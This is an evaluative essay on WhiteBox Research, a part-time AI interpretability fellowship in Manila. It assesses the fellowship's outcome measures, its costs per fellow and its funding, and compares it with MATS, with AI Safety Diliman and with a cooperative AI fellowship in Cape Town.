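The results missing from the funding site are not evidence of failure, since a team that reports its results in a separate document does not need to repeat them there. In a later comment encouraging donors to support Apart Research, Tan said that some WhiteBox fellows had taken part in its sprints but did not mention any going on to Apart Lab. This is weak evidence that none had, because a fellow's success there would have been natural to mention. But the comment was only a few sentences long, and Tan may not have thought of it.

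The team also opened a public market for each of the three goals on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. This was a good idea because it let outsiders disagree with the forecasts and fixed the questions in advance. The markets were less useful as a check on the results, because the person who creates a Manifold market normally decides how it resolves. For the open problems in particular, the team would be judging its own students' work.

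MATS did more to avoid this problem, since it tracked conference acceptances as well as mentors' ratings. Conference reviewers, unlike mentors, have no reason to be generous to the scholars. The 2024 MATS extension had 36 scholars, who worked in London, in Berkeley or remotely. By the follow-up, 75% of them had published a paper, a post or some code, and 57% of that group, or about 43% of all the scholars, had work accepted at a conference.

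Expecting similar numbers from WhiteBox's fellows would be unfair, because the MATS scholars had already completed one research programme. But WhiteBox could have used the same method with little effort. It had six fellows working on open problems, so it needed only to list six titles, link to whatever each person had published by January 2025, and ask one researcher from outside the programme to read them.

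### How the field's questions changed

The open problems were also becoming a poorer measure of research ability. Nanda stopped recommending his list in July 2024, halfway through the Proving Ground and around the time the team set a goal of eight more problems from it in 2025. In January 2025, WhiteBox's adviser Lee Sharkey led a review of the field's open problems. The review had more than 20 co-authors, including Nanda; Joseph Bloom, whom the founders had emailed for advice in 2023; and Joseph Miller, who found the "an" neuron with Neo.

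The review's questions are much broader than those on Nanda's list. Some concern the methods for dividing a network into meaningful parts, working out what each part does, and checking that the explanation is right. Others concern how to use these methods for practical purposes, such as monitoring a model or predicting its behaviour, and how interpretability should inform the way companies and governments handle AI.

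A project like "We has an neuron" takes the first of these questions as settled, because it assumes that neurons and layers are sensible parts to study and then looks for the one that matters. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to divide the model better, but Sharkey and colleagues treat the shortcomings of this method as open problems too. For example, the reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, and the model may rely on what the autoencoder leaves out.

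The six fellows' work was still worthwhile. Someone who has patched a model, found a promising component and then discovered that the explanation fails on other prompts can much better understand the review's concerns about checking explanations. By spring 2024 Tan was defending the problems as practice, and they were still good practice in 2025. But the team had also been counting solved problems as an early sign that a fellow could contribute to the field, and the field was moving on to questions that are much harder to finish by working on Saturdays for one summer.

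## What the fellowship cost and what followed the first cohort

WhiteBox ran its first cohort on about $84,000. Most of this came from two Long-Term Future Fund grants, the smaller of which was $10,120, according to a public grants listing.

| Source | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund donors | $12,420 | $8,836.55 on salaries and $3,583.45 on operations |
| Long-Term Future Fund, November 2023 | $61,460 | Most of the remaining costs |
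| Long-Term Future Fund, second grant | $10,120 | The research phase |
| Total | $84,000 | |

Tan reports that the Manifund money paid the three founders from about the start of December 2023 to early January 2024, and Reynoso for February. It also covered the retreat, room hire, food and other running costs until late March.

The founders had budgeted fairly well. They asked for $73,460 in 2023, and the Manifund donations and the first Long-Term Future Fund grant together came to $73,880. The final total was only about 14% above the original request, even though the Trials ran three weeks longer than planned and the team had grown from 1.9 to 2.5 full-time equivalents by mid-2024.

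### The cost per fellow

The team raised $84,000, which is about $6,500 for each of the 13 people admitted, or $8,400 for each of the ten who entered the Proving Ground. These are rough estimates of the cost per person, based on money raised because Tan's reports on Manifund itemise only the spending that Manifund funded.

The total also includes the founders' own studies and the work of starting an organisation, such as writing a curriculum that later cohorts could reuse. WhiteBox Research had set aside 70% of staff time for finding and training people, and counting only that share of the money lowers the cost to about $4,500 per person admitted. A funder may care more about the cost per person who finished, which was $12,000 if only seven finished, the team's minimum target.

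The fellowship looks cheap compared with MATS, even allowing for its shorter hours. Together, the fellows put in the equivalent of roughly 70 to 100 full-time weeks, so each week cost about $800 to $1,200. The current MATS stipend alone is $1,600 a week, before housing and staff. Much of the difference is that MATS covers living costs, while WhiteBox Research offered fellows an honorarium of 10,000 pesos (about $178) for completing the 240 to 360 hour course. Its fellows therefore had to support themselves, which is easier for a student living with family than for someone who needs paid work on Saturdays.

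WhiteBox was not especially cheap by local standards. The smaller of its two budgets for a second cohort comes to about $47,000 a year per full-time equivalent, including running costs. EA Philippines (2025) spent about half that on the same basis between April 2024 and March 2025, and paid about $20,955 for one full-time staff position. Weekly in-person sessions and an office explain part of the gap. WhiteBox probably also had to pay more for people who could teach interpretability, since they could earn good salaries elsewhere.

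### Paying for a second cohort

In spring 2024 the team sought $92,300 to fund its work until March 2025. Of this, $5,100 was for extra first-cohort costs, such as stipends for mentors and fellows, and the rest was for the second cohort. By the summer the team had raised its request to $136,240, which would pay for 3.75 full-time equivalents for nine months from September. It would also accept $86,400, enough for 2.75 full-time equivalents for eight months. With less, it said, it might continue on a smaller scale.

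Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors who support effective altruism projects, rejected WhiteBox's application. WhiteBox also applied through the Nonlinear Network, which lets projects apply to many funders at once, but no funder showed interest. Meta Charity Funders was willing to fund work in the Philippines, since it provided about 82% of EA Philippines' income in the year to March 2025.

Fourteen donations on Manifund brought in $2,005. The largest was $575, and three were $10 each. Reynoso, by then WhiteBox's programs associate, gave $300, almost 15% of the total, through EA Community Choice, a Manifund scheme that let community members direct money to projects. Reynoso explained the gift by saying that working at WhiteBox had "counterfactually led me to invest a considerable amount of time" in technical safety research.

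Two weeks before the first cohort ended, the team still had no other funding for the second. The Long-Term Future Fund approved a grant in September 2024, and the Manifund donations covered part of that month's salaries. Tan says the grant was $93,200, but a public grants listing shows $86,400, which matches the smaller request. Tan may have misremembered, since swapping two digits in the spring target of $92,300 gives $93,200. Alternatively, the listing may be incomplete.

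WhiteBox depended heavily on the Long-Term Future Fund, which provided about 85% of the money for the first cohort and, on either figure, about 98% of the known money for the second. If the fund's managers had lost interest in interpretability training, WhiteBox would have had little other funding.

### Thirty new fellows

The team had promised more talks and wider recruitment for the second cohort. WhiteBox Research's *Reflections on AI safety and governance research*, an October talk by the Filipino researcher Ayrton San Joaquin, drew 36 people. WhiteBox also supported an online discussion on 25 October 2024 about whether AI safety in Asia should focus on existential risks or a broader range of harms. The other supporter was DOST-ASTI, a Philippine government science agency, according to its *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents Virtual Roundtable* (2024). These events covered much more than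 interpretability, so they could reach people who might be put off by a course on neural networks.

Applications closed on 9 December 2024, according to EA Philippines' *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024), which misprints the year as 2025. EA Philippines' *January 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reports that WhiteBox accepted 30 people and held its first session around the end of January.

This intake was more than twice the size of the first cohort, for a similar amount of money. The cost per person admitted fell to about $2,900 or $3,100, depending on which figure for the grant is right. But the smaller budget allowed for only a slightly larger team, so the number of fellows per full-time equivalent rose from about five to about eleven. Finding enough mentors for the research phase would also have been harder. The team may have expected many fellows to drop out, since it aimed for only 12 to complete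 the Trials and ten to complete the Proving Ground. If exactly ten finished, the cost per finisher was about $9,000, so the larger intake would have saved little per finisher.

The late start also meant that the smaller budget, which covered costs until the end of April, could run out before the course ended. The team had planned to run the course from about October to March, but a five-month course that began in late January would end in late June. The team had to make the money last longer, find more or shorten the course, and it is unclear which it did. Tan's final reports on Manifund describe the second cohort's progress "so far", so they came too early to give its results. It is not publicly clear how many of the 30 finished or what research they produced.

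### The regional round and WhiteBox's later status

The team had hoped to run a third round in June 2025, open to people from across Southeast Asia. Tan first described it as a full-time programme of one to two months. By mid-2024 the plan was a bootcamp of two to four weeks, possibly with flights to Manila for participants. If the second cohort ran for its full five months, the two programmes would have overlapped.

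There is no clear evidence that this round took place. AI Safety Diliman's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, a page for a later event in Manila, says that Reynoso mentored WhiteBox fellows in the Philippines and "across APAC" (Asia-Pacific). On an undated donation page, WhiteBox Research describes its mission as developing researchers in Asia, whereas it had earlier said Southeast Asia. The team may have worked with people in other countries, but those people could have joined the second cohort or received mentoring online.

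WhiteBox's current status is also uncertain. Tan now works at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, helping other organisations find people to work on AI, and describes WhiteBox in the past tense. Reynoso has left too, so at least two of the three people who were running WhiteBox in mid-2024 are gone. Its donation page lists it as a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, a Texas charity, so it might have closed without the filings a separate charity would make. It might equally have continued under Urzo or someone new.

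### Manila's AI safety community in 2026

Reynoso became WhiteBox's learning director, designed a mechanistic interpretability curriculum, and then took up an interpretability research fellowship at Pivotal Research. This is the clearest example of someone moving from WhiteBox into a research post, and Reynoso had already credited WhiteBox with the change of direction. But Reynoso was a machine-learning engineer before joining, and joined as an employee, not a fellow, so the move does not count towards the team's original goal of three capable researchers. Araujo's hope that the organisers would learn by doing looks better supported than the hope that the course would turn beginners into researchers.

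Reynoso later spoke at an introductory event for AI Safety Diliman, a new group at the University of the Philippines' Diliman campus in Metro Manila. Twenty-five people attended. The group trains people early in their careers for alignment research or AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI). Its president, Lexley Villasis, won the AI and Democracy Hackathon with Reynoso and Enclonar in 2024.

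The group has so far put more visible effort into governance than interpretability. Its AI Governance Accelerator gave teams mentors, and the teams were due to present their projects at a demo day in Quezon City on 24 May 2026. AI Safety Diliman's *AI Governance Accelerator Project Demo Day* lists nine projects, including ones on AI bills in the Philippine Congress, AI in schools and judges' use of AI. Another planned discussions with outsourcing workers about how AI is changing their productivity targets and how employers monitor them.

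Only one of the nine projects was clearly a study of AI models themselves. It examined how language models respond to questions about the impeachment of Philippine Vice President Sara Duterte. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026), the team wanted to know whether models take a side, avoid the question or give inconsistent answers when the wording or language changes. The newspaper published the article three days before the event, so it describes the projects' aims but not the quality of their results.

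AI Safety Diliman argues that the Philippines imports AI systems and has to deal with the consequences without controlling how foreign companies train them. Studying those consequences gives local researchers a more natural advantage than interpretability does. Someone in Manila can examine GPT-2 as well as someone in Berkeley, but probably no better. They are much better placed to interview Filipino call-centre workers, or to notice that a model gives a different answer in Tagalog. However, most of these projects would do little to help researchers discover whether a powerful model is deceiving them, which was the original reason for training people in interpretability.

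WhiteBox and AI Safety Diliman have people in common, but this does not show that one led to the other. Reynoso and Villasis also worked together outside WhiteBox. EA Philippines' *December 2024 Newsletter* (2025) credits them and Lenz Dagohoy with running a programme in Singapore for about 20 people, called Condor Global Southeast Asia. The two might also have met through the local effective altruism community or the university, since Reynoso studied at Diliman and had been an officer in a student effective altruism group. AI Safety Diliman's biography of Villasis describes work for Condor but does not mention WhiteBox. The group lists its supporters as Kairos, which helps build the AI safety field, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, its fiscal sponsor.

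WhiteBox probably contributed to the new group by giving Reynoso useful experience teaching AI safety. Proving a larger influence would require more evidence, such as an account from Villasis of why the group started or confirmation that former fellows helped run it. The governance projects alone are not evidence of WhiteBox's influence, because its own course taught interpretability, a quite different subject.

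### A different model in Cape Town

A fellowship in South Africa had much less trouble finding senior mentors. Ten people spent three months in Cape Town in early 2026 researching cooperative AI, or how AI systems and people can work together without harmful conflict. *Announcing the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025) advertised full funding and mentors from institutions including Google DeepMind, Oxford and MIT. WhiteBox's Proving Ground was the same size and length, but was part-time and had only three external mentors.

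Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* explains that AI Safety South Africa ran the Cape Town programme with several established partners. The foundation provided money and research oversight. The organisers built on an existing fellowship's methods, hired research managers to support the fellows between meetings with mentors, and obtained computing power from the company Lambda. WhiteBox's founders, by contrast, had to write most of their own course and look for mentors by email and through public appeals. The Cape Town programme shows that a local organiser far from a hub can get senior mentors from elsewhere if a well-connected partner is willing to recruit them.

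Cape Town was also much more selective. It accepted about one applicant in 100, which implies roughly 1,000 applications, while WhiteBox accepted about one in four for its first cohort. The Cape Town fellows came from at least eight countries, including China, India and the United States. One pair presented a tool that tests whether AI agents can represent people's views faithfully in a group discussion, and another fellow presented a benchmark for when agents should share private information. The foundation, which helped pay for the programme, calls it a success, but its announcement does not give the cost or compare the fellows' later careers with those of rejected applicants.

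The organisers had so many applicants that they could choose people who were already close to doing good research. The programme is therefore encouraging evidence that strong researchers and mentors will join a fellowship far from London and Berkeley. It is much weaker evidence that a small team there can train local beginners, which was the harder task WhiteBox had set itself.
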